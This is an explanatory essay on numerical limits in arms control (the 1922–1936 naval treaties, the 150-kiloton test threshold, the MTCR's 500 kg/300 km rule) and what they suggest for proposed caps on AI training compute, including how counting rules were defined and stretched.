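# Numerical Caps in Arms Control as Models for Ceilings on AI

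## Numerical caps and the three regimes that used them

A numerical cap in arms control permits a weapon or an activity up to a stated number and forbids it above that number. Under the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, five naval powers could keep and replace their battleships, but no new battleship could weigh more than 35,000 tons. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 let the United States and the Soviet Union continue underground nuclear tests of up to 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. Since 1987 a group of missile-making states has agreed to refuse, in nearly every case, to export a rocket or drone that can carry 500 kg over 300 km. Some researchers and campaigners now want a similar cap on the amount of computation that anyone may use to train an AI system. No binding international cap on AI training is in force as of December 2026, so evidence of how states behave under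 such limits has to come from older agreements.

A ban, by contrast, sets the number at zero. The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1996, bars both military and civilian nuclear explosions. Thirty years later, it has still not taken effect, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

A trigger threshold is a number above which extra duties apply while the activity stays legal. The 150-kiloton treaty contains both a cap and triggers. According to *Threshold Test Ban Treaty*, a history from the Federation of American Scientists, rules that the two governments agreed in 1990 provided for on-site inspection of tests with a planned yield above 35 kilotons and, above 50 kilotons, also for measuring the explosion with instruments near the blast. A 100-kiloton test was therefore legal but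 subject to foreign inspection, whereas a test planned at 160 kilotons was illegal even if inspectors were present. A state can cross a trigger by accepting disclosure and inconvenience, but to cross a cap it has to break the agreement, renegotiate it or leave.

Caps also differ in what the number applies to. A limit per item restricts the size of each ship or explosion but not the quantity. The test treaty calls for both sides to keep their tests "to a minimum" but sets no figure, so either could conduct as many 150-kiloton tests as it liked. A limit on the total restricts the whole stock and lets its owner decide how to divide it. The 1922 treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of capital ships each and Japan 315,000. At the maximum size of 35,000 tons a ship, that comes to fifteen ships for each of the larger navies and nine for Japan. A limit on transfer applies when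 an item changes hands across a border and doesn't restrict the seller's own arsenal.

One agreement can combine these forms. The Washington treaty used all of them, since it also barred its parties from selling or giving warships to foreign navies and from building oversized ones for countries outside the treaty. A 1976 companion to the test treaty, which covered peaceful nuclear explosions such as those used for excavation, capped individual explosions at 150 kilotons and groups of explosions at 1,500 kilotons, according to FAS.

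### The naval treaties of 1922, 1930 and 1936

The Washington treaty came out of exhaustion and debt after the First World War. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022), a history for the US Navy, describes voters who blamed arms races for the war and governments that could not afford another one. France and Italy had war damage to repair, and the United States had fallen into a deep recession. Charles Evans Hughes, the American secretary of state, convened the conference in November 1921. The United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy signed the treaty on 6 February 1922, and it took effect on 17 August 1923.

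The treaty text, in Foreign Relations of the United States' *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1922), mainly limits capital ships, which it defines as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that exceed 10,000 tons or carry a gun above 8 inches in caliber. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons of standard displacement (roughly, the ship's weight when ready for war but without fuel) or carry a gun above 16 inches. France and Italy were each allowed a total of 175,000 tons of capital ships, a third of the American and British figure. The treaty capped total aircraft carrier tonnage separately, at 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 81,000 for Japan and 60,000 each for France and Italy. It limited cruisers and other smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns per ship but did not limit their total.

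The totals for capital ships applied to "replacement tonnage", the fleet that each navy would have once new ships had replaced old ones. Britain's retained ships came to 558,950 tons after its first round of scrapping, well above its total of 525,000. Replacement was deliberately slow, since with a few exceptions no party could start a new capital ship until November 1931.

Two London treaties followed. All five powers signed the first on 22 April 1930, but its central part bound only the United States, Britain with its dominions, and Japan. NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* reproduces the text. The central part capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, which the 1922 treaty had not done. For example, the United States could have 180,000 tons of cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches, Britain 146,800 and Japan 108,400,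 while each could have 52,700 tons of submarines. All five powers also gave up their right to start replacement battleships between 1931 and 1936, except that France and Italy could still build some tonnage they had not yet used.

Japan gave notice in 1934 that it would not renew, as Somogyi and Blanton recount, and the tonnage limits of both treaties lapsed at the end of 1936. On 25 March 1936, the United States, France, and Britain with its dominions and India signed a second London treaty without Japan or Italy. Its text, in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, sets no limits on total tonnage. It kept the 35,000-ton limit for a battleship, lowered the limit for a carrier from 27,000 tons to 23,000, and required each party to announce a new ship's details at least four months before laying the keel. The parties meant it to run until the end of 1942.

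### The Threshold Test Ban Treaty

A 1963 treaty banned American, Soviet and British nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water, but did not limit the size of underground tests. On 3 July 1974, Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed an agreement in Moscow that did. The *Treaty on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests* (1974), available from FAS, bars each side from conducting underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons from 31 March 1976.

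The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT)* (2017) puts 150 kilotons at about ten times the Hiroshima bomb. That was still small by Cold War standards. The largest American test, Castle Bravo in 1954, had released 15,000 kilotons, and the largest Soviet test, in 1961, about 50,000. Both countries had held many tests above 150 kilotons during the 1960s. Under the cap, neither could any longer test a new half-megaton warhead at full power.

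The 150-kiloton cap had no legal force for years because neither government ratified the treaty. In 1976 each separately announced that it would observe the limit in the meantime, and the arrangement rested on these announcements until new verification rules made ratification possible and the treaty entered into force on 11 December 1990. The treaty renews automatically every five years unless one side gives notice, and either side may withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

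Limits on nuclear testing matter again. Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to resume nuclear tests. If they did, the old cap would come back into use, because the comprehensive ban is still not in force.

### The Missile Technology Control Regime

The missile limit belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR), which is by its own description an informal political understanding. It is not a treaty, imposes no legal obligations and has no verification system. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's profile *Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR)* traces the regime to talks that began in 1983 among France, Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States. Canada and Japan joined later, an interim agreement followed in 1985, and the seven governments announced the regime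 on 16 April 1987. It now has 35 members, called partners. Russia joined in 1995 and India in 2016. China applied in 2004 and is still not a member, though it has pledged to follow the guidelines.

The partners keep a common list of goods and technology in two parts. Category I covers the most sensitive items: complete rockets and unmanned aircraft that can deliver at least 500 kg to a range of at least 300 km, their major subsystems such as rocket stages and guidance sets, the related software and technology, and the factories that make them. It includes space launchers because their technology is "virtually identical" to that of a ballistic missile, according to the MTCR's *Missile Technology Control Regime*. Category II covers less sensitive components and materials, many with civilian uses, and complete systems that can fly at least 300 km but cannot carry 500 kg that far.

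Category I exports face a "strong presumption" of denial, whatever the buyer's stated purpose. Under the MTCR's *Guidelines for transfer*, a government may approve one only rarely, and only if it obtains binding assurances from the buyer's government and takes responsibility for how the buyer uses the item. It may never export factories for Category I systems. Category II exports also need a license, but the exporting government judges each case on its merits unless it concludes that the buyer intends the item for weapons of mass destruction. The strong presumption of denial then applies to any missile, however small.

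In the terms set out above, Category I is close to a cap on transfer, with rare exceptions, and Category II is a trigger threshold. Each exporter decides when to make those exceptions. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Technology Control Regime at a Glance* notes that no member can veto another's sale and that the regime has no penalties, although American law imposes sanctions for some transfers. Members also interpret the rules for themselves. In 2025 the United States began to review exports of large drones much as it reviews exports of manned fighter aircraft, as the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Reinterprets MTCR Rules to Fast Track Drone Sales* describes.

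| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 1922 | Five powers sign the Washington Naval Treaty, in force from August 1923 |
| April 1930 | First London treaty adds total tonnages for cruisers, destroyers and submarines |
| March 1936 | Second London treaty keeps limits per ship and drops the totals |
| December 1936 | The Washington treaty and the 1930 tonnage limits expire |
| July 1974 | The United States and the Soviet Union sign the Threshold Test Ban Treaty |
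| March 1976 | Starting date for the 150-kiloton limit |
| April 1987 | Seven governments announce the Missile Technology Control Regime |
| December 1990 | The Threshold Test Ban Treaty enters into force |

### Training compute and the idea of capping it

The AI systems in question are models. A model is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, that turns an input such as a sentence into an output such as the next word. Training sets those numbers. A program feeds the model a passage of text, compares the model's prediction of the next token (a fragment of a word) with the actual one, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After the program has repeated this over trillions of tokens, the model can write, answer questions and produce computer code.

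A model's training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Each FLOP is a single addition or multiplication. A common rule of thumb for language models is six FLOP per parameter per token, two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. A model with 100 billion parameters that trains on 10 trillion tokens therefore needs about 6 × 10¹¹ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

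The total does not depend on speed, so a cap on training compute would treat a fast run and a slow one alike. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform up to about 10¹⁵ operations a second and in practice achieves perhaps 40% of that. Ten thousand of them would finish the example in two and a half weeks, while one thousand would need almost six months.

After a model has learned from text, developers train it further in a stage called post-training. One method is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and a scoring system rewards the better attempts. Inference means running a model to get answers. It uses computation every time, and a model that reasons at length before it replies uses much more than one that replies at once. Training and inference overlap, because the model produces its attempts in reinforcement learning by inference.

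People who propose a cap fear that developers will build systems too capable to control before methods exist to make them safe. They would like to limit capability, and some propose doing so directly. But nobody can determine a model's abilities from its design, and tests of a finished model come after the risky step of building it. Training compute is easier to limit. With a given method, more compute has generally produced a more capable model, and a developer can estimate the amount before starting. The largest runs also need thousands of specialized chips and a great deal of electricity, which are hard to hide. Compute is a proxy measure, a quantity that one can count and limit in place of the power or danger that matters, as tonnage was for the fighting strength of a fleet.

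The draft agreements that researchers have published cap each training run, a per-item limit like the 35,000-ton limit on a battleship. Existing law is less restrictive. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and requires its developer to do extra testing and reporting. This number is a trigger threshold, so developers may still train models of any size.

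## Why tonnage, yield and missile range were chosen as measures

Tonnage, yield and missile range are proxies for military power, which depends on many things, including the skill of the people who operate the weapons. These measures came from engineering, but the limits set on them came mostly from bargaining and from the weapons the parties already had.

### Displacement and the strength of a fleet

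A floating ship pushes aside its own weight of water, so its displacement equals its weight. A limit on displacement therefore caps the total weight the designer can divide among guns, armor, engines, fuel and hull. The weight of a shell grows with roughly the cube of its diameter, so a 16-inch shell weighs about a fifth more than a 15-inch shell of the same shape, and it needs a heavier gun and mounting. Engine power grows with roughly the cube of speed, so raising a battleship's speed from 21 knots to 27 takes about twice the power.

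*Decline of the Dreadnought* (Gamble, 1993), a study of Britain's part in the Washington conference, gives an example of how a tonnage limit forces a trade-off between guns and protection. The Admiralty, which ran the British navy, wanted its next battleships to displace 45,000 tons and carry 16-inch guns. It regarded that size as the minimum for adequate protection, speed and range. In December 1921 it told its delegation that a 35,000-ton ship with enough protection against torpedoes could carry only nine 15-inch guns.

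A ship's weight limits the guns, armor and speed it can combine, but it doesn't measure the quality or age of the design. Naval experts thought much less of battleships designed before the battle of Jutland in 1916, and the Admiralty initially wanted the Washington conference to count only newer ones. The conference counted both old and new ships by weight, though it let Britain keep extra tonnage for some years to make up for the age of its fleet.

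A fleet's strength also depends on where it has to fight, which tonnage does not measure. Japanese and American planners both expected a war between them to end in a great battle in the Pacific. An American fleet that crossed the ocean without bases on the way would arrive weaker than its tonnage indicated. According to the U.S. Naval Institute's history of the naval treaties, Japan accepted a lower ratio than it wanted once the United States and Britain had agreed to freeze fortifications on many Pacific islands.

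Charles Evans Hughes, who presented the American plan, also assumed that capital-ship tonnage was a fair measure of a whole navy's strength. His naval experts had advised him that smaller warships would be in reasonable proportion to it. David Lloyd George, the British prime minister, was not convinced. He called both countries' capital ships powerful and costly but obsolescent, and worried that submarines would keep improving while battleship design stood still. The conference failed to limit submarine tonnage, and the growth of air power later made capital-ship tonnage an even less reliable measure of naval strength.

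British naval experts would have preferred to limit only the number of ships. The Admiralty wanted rules simple enough to prevent cheating, and a cabinet subcommittee had decided that Britain should not let foreigners inspect its warships closely. Outsiders can count battleships much more easily than they can weigh them. Admiral Ernle Chatfield, the delegation's senior naval adviser for most of the conference, still argued in mid-December that countries could cheat on tonnage limits. He was right, but his staff also stood to gain from a limit on numbers alone, which would have let Britain build the 48,000-ton ships its navy wanted.

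A navy that cannot add ships can still build larger ones, but a limit on total tonnage forces it to give up tonnage elsewhere. In December Britain asked to build two ships comparable to its largest warship, the Hood, at more than 41,000 tons. The chief delegates of the three largest navies calculated that Britain would have to scrap an additional battle cruiser, and later either build some ships smaller than 35,000 tons or have fourteen full-size ships instead of fifteen. Hughes appealed to Britain to drop the idea, and Britain accepted the standard limit.

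### How the conference arrived at its tonnages

The US Navy's General Board, a panel of senior officers, first recommended that the American and British battle fleets grow to 1,000,000 tons each and the Japanese to 600,000. Hughes proposed the same 5:5:3 ratio at half the tonnage. In the speech that opened the conference, which the US Senate printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (1921), he also proposed to stop building at once and offered to scrap fifteen American ships under construction, on which the country had already spent more than $330 million.

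Hughes used existing strength as his basis because it looked like a matter of fact, while he saw no way to settle what each country needed. He argued that one nation was as free to compete as another and that each could find grounds for its program. He told the Japanese delegation that a debate about national requirements would be "endless and inconclusive".

Measuring navies by tonnage required rules for counting unfinished ships. The American experts counted them in proportion to how much had been built, while the Japanese experts wanted to count only ships that were ready to fight. Gamble recounts that the Americans first put Japan's strength at 49% of their own and raised it to about 58% after Japanese objections. Japan's naval advisers applied what they took to be the same principle and arrived at 70%. The treaty gave Japan 60%.

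The battleship Mutsu caused the last part of this dispute. Hughes had listed it for scrapping as a ship that Japan had launched but not finished. The Japanese delegates replied that it was already in service and that schoolchildren had helped to pay for it. If Japan kept a second battleship of the newest type, the other two navies wanted compensation, and Theodore Roosevelt Jr., the assistant secretary of the navy, drafted the trade:

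- Japan kept the Mutsu and gave up the older Settsu, a net gain of 13,600 tons.
- The United States completed two more of its newest battleships and scrapped two old ones, a net gain of 25,200 tons.
- Britain, which had no battleships under construction, could build two of 35,000 tons and would then scrap four older ships.

The permanent totals rose by 5%, from 500,000 tons to 525,000 for the two larger navies and from 300,000 to 315,000 for Japan, which left the ratio unchanged.

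Hughes gave no reason in his written proposal for the limit of 35,000 tons per ship. The limit was slightly above the 32,600 tons of the newest American battleships and well below the tonnage of Britain's Hood. The United States, which drafted the limit, could therefore meet it with ships much like those it had just completed, but Britain could not.

The line between capital ships and cruisers also followed an existing design. On 28 December 1921, Hughes proposed limiting smaller warships to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns. Lord Lee, the British navy minister, agreed that cruisers needed an upper limit, since otherwise countries could build "capital ships in disguise". Naval Gazing's *The Washington Naval Treaty* (2018), a post on a naval history blog, traces the figures to Britain's Hawkins class, large cruisers that Britain wanted to keep. These ships displaced slightly less than 10,000 tons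 and carried 7.5-inch guns, and the conference rounded both figures up.

For aircraft carriers, the delegates began with a total tonnage for each country and then adjusted it to allow a whole number of ships. Hughes first offered the United States and Britain 80,000 tons each and Japan 48,000, with a maximum of 27,000 tons per carrier. The Japanese delegate objected that this gave his country about a carrier and a half. Hughes then proposed 135,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 81,000 for Japan, enough for exactly five and three carriers of the maximum size. The delegates accepted these figures at the same meeting.

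### Yield and the damage a warhead does

The blast from a nuclear explosion spreads in three dimensions, so its energy fills a volume. The distance R at which it still reaches a given pressure therefore grows with the cube root of the yield Y:

R ∝ Y^(1/3)

Reducing a warhead's yield from 1 megaton to 150 kilotons multiplies its blast radius by the cube root of 0.15, or 0.53. The yield falls by 85%, but the radius falls by only 47% and the area within it by 72%. A cap on yield therefore reduces the damage each warhead can do to a city by much less than it reduces the yield.

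Against a target such as a missile silo, which engineers have hardened to survive anything but a near hit, accuracy matters more. A standard approximation for the chance that one warhead destroys such a target is:

P = 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²)

A warhead's chance of destroying a silo is 1 − 0.5^((R/C)²), where R is the distance within which the explosion destroys the target and C is the typical miss distance, the radius of the circle in which half of the warheads land. Because R grows with the cube root of the yield Y, the exponent grows with Y^(2/3)/C². A 1-megaton warhead whose lethal radius equals its typical miss distance has a 50% chance of success. A 150-kiloton warhead on the same missile has a chance of about 18%, but if engineers then halve the miss distance, the chance rises to about 54%. Halving the miss distance quadruples the exponent, which would otherwise require eight times the yield,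 since 8^(2/3) is 4. A cap on yield could therefore protect silos only if accuracy did not improve, and it was already improving.

The 1974 treaty was looser still, because it limited tests but not warheads already in service. Both countries had essentially finished developing their largest warheads by the early 1970s. Between 1969 and 1973 the United States tested seven devices above 150 kilotons and the Soviet Union eighteen. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt called a threshold ban "essentially a cosmetic agreement" in *Threshold Test Ban and Your Moscow Trip*, a March 1974 memorandum to Secretary of State Henry Kissinger. They pointed out that designers could test some improvements to larger weapons at reduced yield. American officials had once expected the main security benefit to be stopping the Soviet Union from developing small, accurate warheads for use against silos, but the two advisers thought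 it had probably tested suitable ones by 1974.

### How the two governments settled on 150 kilotons

American officials first discussed the limit in terms of seismic magnitude, a logarithmic measure of the shaking that distant instruments record. The other side can observe magnitude directly, but its relation to yield depends on the rock. By Lodal and Sonnenfeldt's figures, a limit of magnitude 4.5 would allow about 5 kilotons in hard rock and 50 in soft rock, and one of 4.0 would allow anything from 2 to 20. A tester could also keep a larger explosion under a magnitude limit by setting off the device in a large cavity, which muffles the signal. A yield limit doesn't reward this because it applies to the explosion itself, but the other side then has to work out the yield from the signal.

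A threshold appealed to the two advisers partly because governments could set it at any level. They wrote that it could match both what instruments could verify and how much testing the United States wanted to continue. Their highest option, a seismic magnitude of 5.75, corresponded to about 140 kilotons in hard rock. They warned that the world would laugh at so high a limit unless the parties also promised to lower it over time, but still recommended it if Kissinger wanted to name a figure in Moscow.

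In June 1974 the Department of Defense and the Atomic Energy Commission, the two agencies in charge of American nuclear weapons, asked for a threshold of seismic magnitude 5.8 and an annual quota of five tests (*DoD and AEC Position on Threshold Test Ban*, 1974). Meanwhile, the White House was making sure that a limit would interfere little with essential testing. In *National Security Decision Memorandum 256* (1974), Kissinger passed on President Nixon's order that the agencies plan to finish all essential tests above 100 kilotons by the start of 1976, three months before the treaty's limit took effect.

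The Soviet weapons ministry and the military had in mind a more complicated limit, which one of the Soviet negotiators later recalled as a sliding scale of roughly one or two explosions above a megaton, three or four of 500 kilotons, and more at lower yields. The American delegation would not discuss numbers, and the Soviet side saw that such a scale would require stricter monitoring than it was willing to accept. The negotiators finished the text of the treaty in about three weeks and left a blank for the threshold.

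Two accounts describe how the leaders filled it. The same Soviet negotiator, who was not in the room, wrote one in his diary in March 1984 after talking with William Hyland, an American official who had attended the summit. In this version, the American military wanted 600 kilotons, Kissinger thought that far too high, and he and Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, agreed on 200. Kissinger then decided that even 200 was too much and had Nixon propose 150. Leonid Brezhnev and two colleagues conferred in another room, then returned and accepted. When Gromyko protested that the Americans had already agreed to 200, Alexei Kosygin, the Soviet premier, told him to sit down and listen.

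The American minutes, in the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, give a less dramatic account than the diary. Kissinger reports that his side proposed 150 kilotons to Gromyko that morning. Brezhnev accepts the figure in his first long statement, calls it "a big concession", and suggests setting aside "second-rate matters, details about water and sand". Gromyko's only contribution to the exchange over the number is the word "kilotons". The minutes don't mention an adjournment or the figure of 200, although Kissinger and Gromyko could have discussed 200 at an earlier meeting. The diarist heard the story second-hand ten years later, so the minutes deserve more weight on what happened in the room.

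In both versions the Americans proposed 150 kilotons and Brezhnev accepted it within one session, and neither version contains a technical argument for choosing 150 over nearby figures. The exact figure mattered little, because a 200-kiloton explosion has a blast radius only 10% larger than a 150-kiloton one. Even the 600 kilotons that the American military reportedly wanted would have increased the radius by only 59%.

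### Payload and range

Missile designers can trade payload for range. The range of a short-range ballistic missile depends mainly on its speed when the engine stops, and a lighter missile reaches a higher speed on the same fuel. For example, a simple rocket might weigh 1,000 kg without propellant or warhead, carry 4,000 kg of propellant, have an exhaust speed of 2.2 km a second and lose 0.7 km a second to gravity and air resistance. With a 1,000 kg warhead, it reaches about 1.7 km a second and flies 300 km. With a 500 kg warhead, it reaches almost 2.2 km a second and flies about 475 km. A limit on range would therefore mean little unless it also specified the payload.

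The founders of the Missile Technology Control Regime wanted to keep nuclear delivery systems from spreading, and they based its thresholds, a 500 kg payload and a 300 km range, on that aim. *A Chronology of the Missile Technology Control Regime* (Ozga 1994) gives the reasoning, citing a Canadian government release. A country new to nuclear weapons would probably begin with crude, heavy warheads, and 500 kg allowed for that. The 300 km range matched the distances in most of the regions where a government might consider using a nuclear missile. According to the release, it was also a convenient and workable figure for organizing export controls.

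The payload figure has a better technical basis than the range figure. The bomb that destroyed Nagasaki weighed more than 4,500 kg, so a 500 kg limit allowed for the possibility that a new nuclear state would build a much lighter weapon than the first American designs. The range figure fits some regions badly. Seoul is about 200 km from Pyongyang, so a missile with a range well below the limit could reach it.

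The Missile Technology Control Regime's thresholds of 500 kg payload and 300 km range don't measure accuracy, and both assume a nuclear warhead. Ozga notes that rockets far below those thresholds can carry chemical and biological warheads. When members extended the regime to cover those weapons in 1993, the thresholds therefore missed some of the rockets that could deliver them.

### Schelling's case against points on a scale

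Thomas Schelling, an American economist who studied bargaining and war, gave a general reason to distrust such numbers. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he described asking people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station, and nearly all of those chose noon. People who cannot talk settle on whatever option stands out, and Schelling called that option a focal point.

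In *Arms and Influence* (1966), Thomas Schelling explained how enemies limit their wars by contrasting a rule of no poison gas with a rule of some gas. If some gas is allowed, the two sides have to agree on how much, where and against whom, and each can suspect that the other reads the rule differently. A rule of no gas needs no such agreement, and the first breach is obvious. A limit partway along a scale is harder to hold because the points next to it look almost the same. A side that concedes a small step past the limit cannot explain why it would refuse the next one, and its opponent knows this.

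Admiral David Beatty, the head of the British navy, had made much the same argument at Washington. He told his delegation that if the conference limited submarines by size, each country would propose the size that suited it, and that complete abolition might be easier to defend. His warning about numbers proved right. Hughes proposed 90,000 tons of submarines for the larger navies, then 60,000, and offered France the 31,391 tons it already had. France demanded 90,000, and the talks on submarine tonnage collapsed. Abolition also failed because France, Italy and Japan rejected it and Hughes's own naval advisers opposed it. A complete ban may be easier to maintain than a numerical limit, but countries that want the weapon must give up more and may never agree to it.

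Schelling accepted that numbers could be focal. He observed that negotiators often settle long arguments about complicated formulas with something crude, such as equal shares or shares in proportion to a quantity everyone can see. The 5:5:3 ratio fits this pattern well. Negotiators based it on the existing fleets and kept it through the quarrel over the Mutsu, even though they changed the tonnage totals.

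The 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests is harder to reconcile with Schelling's argument. Limits of 100, 200 and 600 kilotons had also been considered, and nothing made 150 stand out until Nixon proposed it. Several American agencies opposed any threshold because they thought it would lead to a complete ban, as Schelling's reasoning would predict if zero is the only natural stopping place. Yet the limit is still 150, and a complete ban is still not in force. This is probably because Schelling was writing mainly about limits that enemies keep without a written agreement. Once two governments sign an agreement on a number, it stands out from other numbers, however arbitrary it was before. His argument then applies more strongly to questions that the text leaves open, such as how to count.

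### When a measure is usable

A rival must be able to observe the measured quantity in time to respond. A battleship took about three years to build, and the American plan of 1921 required each party to report when it laid a keel and how much the ship would displace. The yield of a test becomes known only after the explosion, but this was tolerable because one illegal test does not put a new weapon into service, so the other side would still have years to react. A government exporting missiles can examine the design before shipping, much as an AI developer can estimate FLOP before a training run. The government has less control over what the buyer does to the missile later.

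The quantity also has to track the danger closely enough that a country is less threatening when it obeys the limit. Displacement was a fairly good measure for comparing individual battleships, but a poor one for whole navies. The radius of blast damage to a city grew only with the cube root of a weapon's yield, and a missile's payload tracked the danger from nuclear warheads but not from chemical ones.

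Finally, the parties must not be able to easily get the same military result with something the limit does not cover. Battleships partly met this condition, because nobody could convert a merchant ship into one. Aircraft did not meet it, and the American plan set no limit on naval aircraft on the ground that navies could readily adapt them from commercial types. In the next war, aircraft sank many of the battleships that the treaty had counted.

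## What counted towards each limit

The Washington treaty limited each battleship to 35,000 tons. The British battleship Nelson, completed in 1927, displaced about 33,300 tons by the treaty's method of measurement, but about 37,800 tons with a full load of fuel and supplies. A numerical limit therefore has no definite meaning until the parties agree on a counting rule, which specifies the condition in which they measure a ship or missile and what they leave out.

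### Standard displacement

Under the 1922 text in Foreign Relations of the United States, a ship's standard displacement is its weight when it is complete, fully crewed and ready for sea. This includes all the ammunition, stores, food and drinking water that the ship is meant to carry in war, but no fuel and no reserve feed water. Reserve feed water is extra fresh water for the steam boilers, which replaces what escapes as the engines run, so longer voyages need more of it.

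The obvious alternative was to weigh each ship with a fixed share of its supplies on board, such as half or two-thirds. According to Naval Gazing, the American delegates objected because their ships needed enough range for the Pacific. Suppose an American battleship needed 5,000 tons of fuel and an Italian one, built for the Mediterranean, needed 2,000. If two-thirds of the fuel counted towards the 35,000 tons, the American designer would have 2,000 tons less than the Italian for guns, armor and engines.

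Leaving out fuel and reserve feed water removed most of the penalty on long-range ships. The United States gained most, and Britain also gained because it needed long-range ships to patrol its empire. Italy lost the advantage it would have had if fuel had counted. Long-range ships were still at some disadvantage, because their bigger tanks and the hull around them counted towards the limit. No ship ever went to sea in the standard condition, because that meant carrying no fuel.

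Only new ships had to follow this definition. Existing ships kept the tonnage their own navies had already given them, so the 1922 fleet totals combined figures from different national systems. The treaty did define a ton as 2,240 pounds, and it let navies that used metric tons, which are about 1.6% lighter, convert their figures.

When the 1930 treaty limited submarines, they needed their own definition of weight because they take in water to dive. The text in NavWeaps counts a submarine's weight on the surface. It leaves out ballast water, fuel, lubricating oil and fresh water, including the drinking water that counted on a cruiser.

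### Protection that did not count

The 1922 treaty froze the design of existing battleships, except that navies could add up to 3,000 tons to each ship for defense against air and submarine attack. They could thicken the deck against bombs or fit bulges, which are compartments along the outside of the hull that make a torpedo explode farther from the ship's interior. With few exceptions, they could not change the side armor or the size, number or general type of mounting of the main guns.

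Under this allowance, the United States, which was to keep eighteen capital ships, could add as much as 54,000 tons, the weight of one and a half new battleships, without changing the ships' tonnage ratings. Some of the added weight also helped in gun battles, because a deck thick enough to stop bombs also stops shells that fall steeply from long range. The delegates seem to have missed this, according to Naval Gazing. The governments also disagreed about whether the clause let them modify old ships so that their guns could point higher and shoot farther. The United States at first thought it did not, but later adopted Britain's view that it did.

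The United States read the clause more generously when it built the aircraft carriers Lexington and Saratoga. The treaty normally limited a carrier to 27,000 tons, but to save money it let each party convert two ships that it would otherwise have to scrap into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States chose two unfinished battle cruisers. Its designers could not make effective carriers of them within 33,000 tons, so the government argued that the 3,000-ton allowance for protection also applied to them. The ships displaced 36,000 tons, a third more than the normal limit, but for almost their whole careers the navy listed them at 33,000 tons with a note about the difference.

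The extra weight also did not count towards the limit on total carrier tonnage. A history of American carriers on the FAS website deducts 66,000 tons for the pair from the American total, which left 69,000 for later ships. At their real weight they would have used 72,000 and left 63,000. The American argument was weak, because the allowance covered the reconstruction of ships that a navy was keeping, and these two were on the list for scrapping. The article that permitted their conversion also had its own limit of 33,000 tons, and the treaty required navies to rate any ship completed later at its full standard displacement.

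Britain claimed its own exclusion for the Nelson class, the two new battleships that the treaty let it build. The ships had compartments that the crew could flood to protect against torpedoes. Naval Gazing's *G3 and Nelson* reports that flooding them added 2,870 tons, made the ship sit 23 inches deeper and slowed it by about a third of a knot. The British held that this water was not part of the ship's standard load and so did not count. If it had counted, Nelson would have displaced roughly 36,200 tons, about 1,200 over the limit.

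The definition gave Britain little support. It excluded by name only fuel and reserve feed water, and the protective water was neither. It also included whatever a ship was meant to carry in war, when a battleship would need protection from torpedoes. In Britain's favour, the ship could sail and fight with the compartments dry, and the treaty had no rule for water that a crew could let in at will. Britain tried to hide its interpretation from the other navies, but most of them worked it out. The secrecy suggests that the British either doubted the others would accept the argument or feared that they would copy it.

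In both cases the government had at least a legal argument for its figure, unlike a navy that simply declared a false tonnage.

### Carriers too small to be carriers

The 1922 treaty defined an aircraft carrier as a warship of more than 10,000 tons designed only to carry aircraft. A smaller ship that did the same job was not legally a carrier, so it did not count towards its country's carrier tonnage limit. Unless it had guns above 8 inches, it was classed with the smaller warships, whose total the treaty did not limit.

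Japan had a strong reason to use this gap, since its carrier total was only three-fifths of the American or British one. In November 1929 it began building the Ryujo, planned at about 8,000 tons. The finished ship could carry 48 aircraft, a little over half as many as the Lexington, on less than a quarter of the displacement. A navy could in principle have built any number of such ships without their counting towards its carrier total.

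The London treaty of April 1930 closed the gap while the Ryujo was still under construction. It redefined a carrier as any surface warship built exclusively to carry aircraft, "whatever its displacement". It also barred carriers of 10,000 tons or less from having guns above 6.1 inches, so that nobody could use the class to build a small cruiser with a flight deck. When the Ryujo entered service in 1933, it counted as a carrier. A later rebuilding took it past 10,000 tons in any case.

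Removing the minimum weight made the definition of a carrier depend entirely on a ship's purpose, which is harder to measure than its weight. The 1930 treaty let navies fit a landing deck to a cruiser or destroyer without counting the ship as a carrier, as long as the ship was not designed or adapted exclusively for aircraft. It forbade adding landing decks to existing battleships.

### Explosions fired together

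The 1976 treaty on peaceful nuclear explosions limited each individual blast to 150 kilotons. But engineers who hoped to dig canals with nuclear explosives planned to fire rows of them almost at once, and a distant seismic station records the combined shaking of the whole row. A briefing paper for American allies, in the U.S. State Department's *Telegram 95986 From the Department of State to the Mission in Geneva*, explains that such stations could not reliably separate the blasts or measure each one's yield.

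Suppose a government announced four blasts of 100 kilotons each but fired one of 250 and three of 50. The total would still be 400 kilotons, and the other side might see no difference from abroad, although one blast would be far over the 150-kiloton limit. The negotiators could have prevented this by applying that limit to the whole row of blasts as if it were a single explosion, but that would have ruled out the largest excavation projects.

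The treaty created a separate category for group explosions. The treaty text at the University of Minnesota Human Rights Library defines a group explosion as two or more blasts, each no more than five seconds after the one before, whose firing points can all be linked by straight lines of up to 40 km each. Five charges placed 40 km apart in a line could therefore stretch over 160 km and still form one group.

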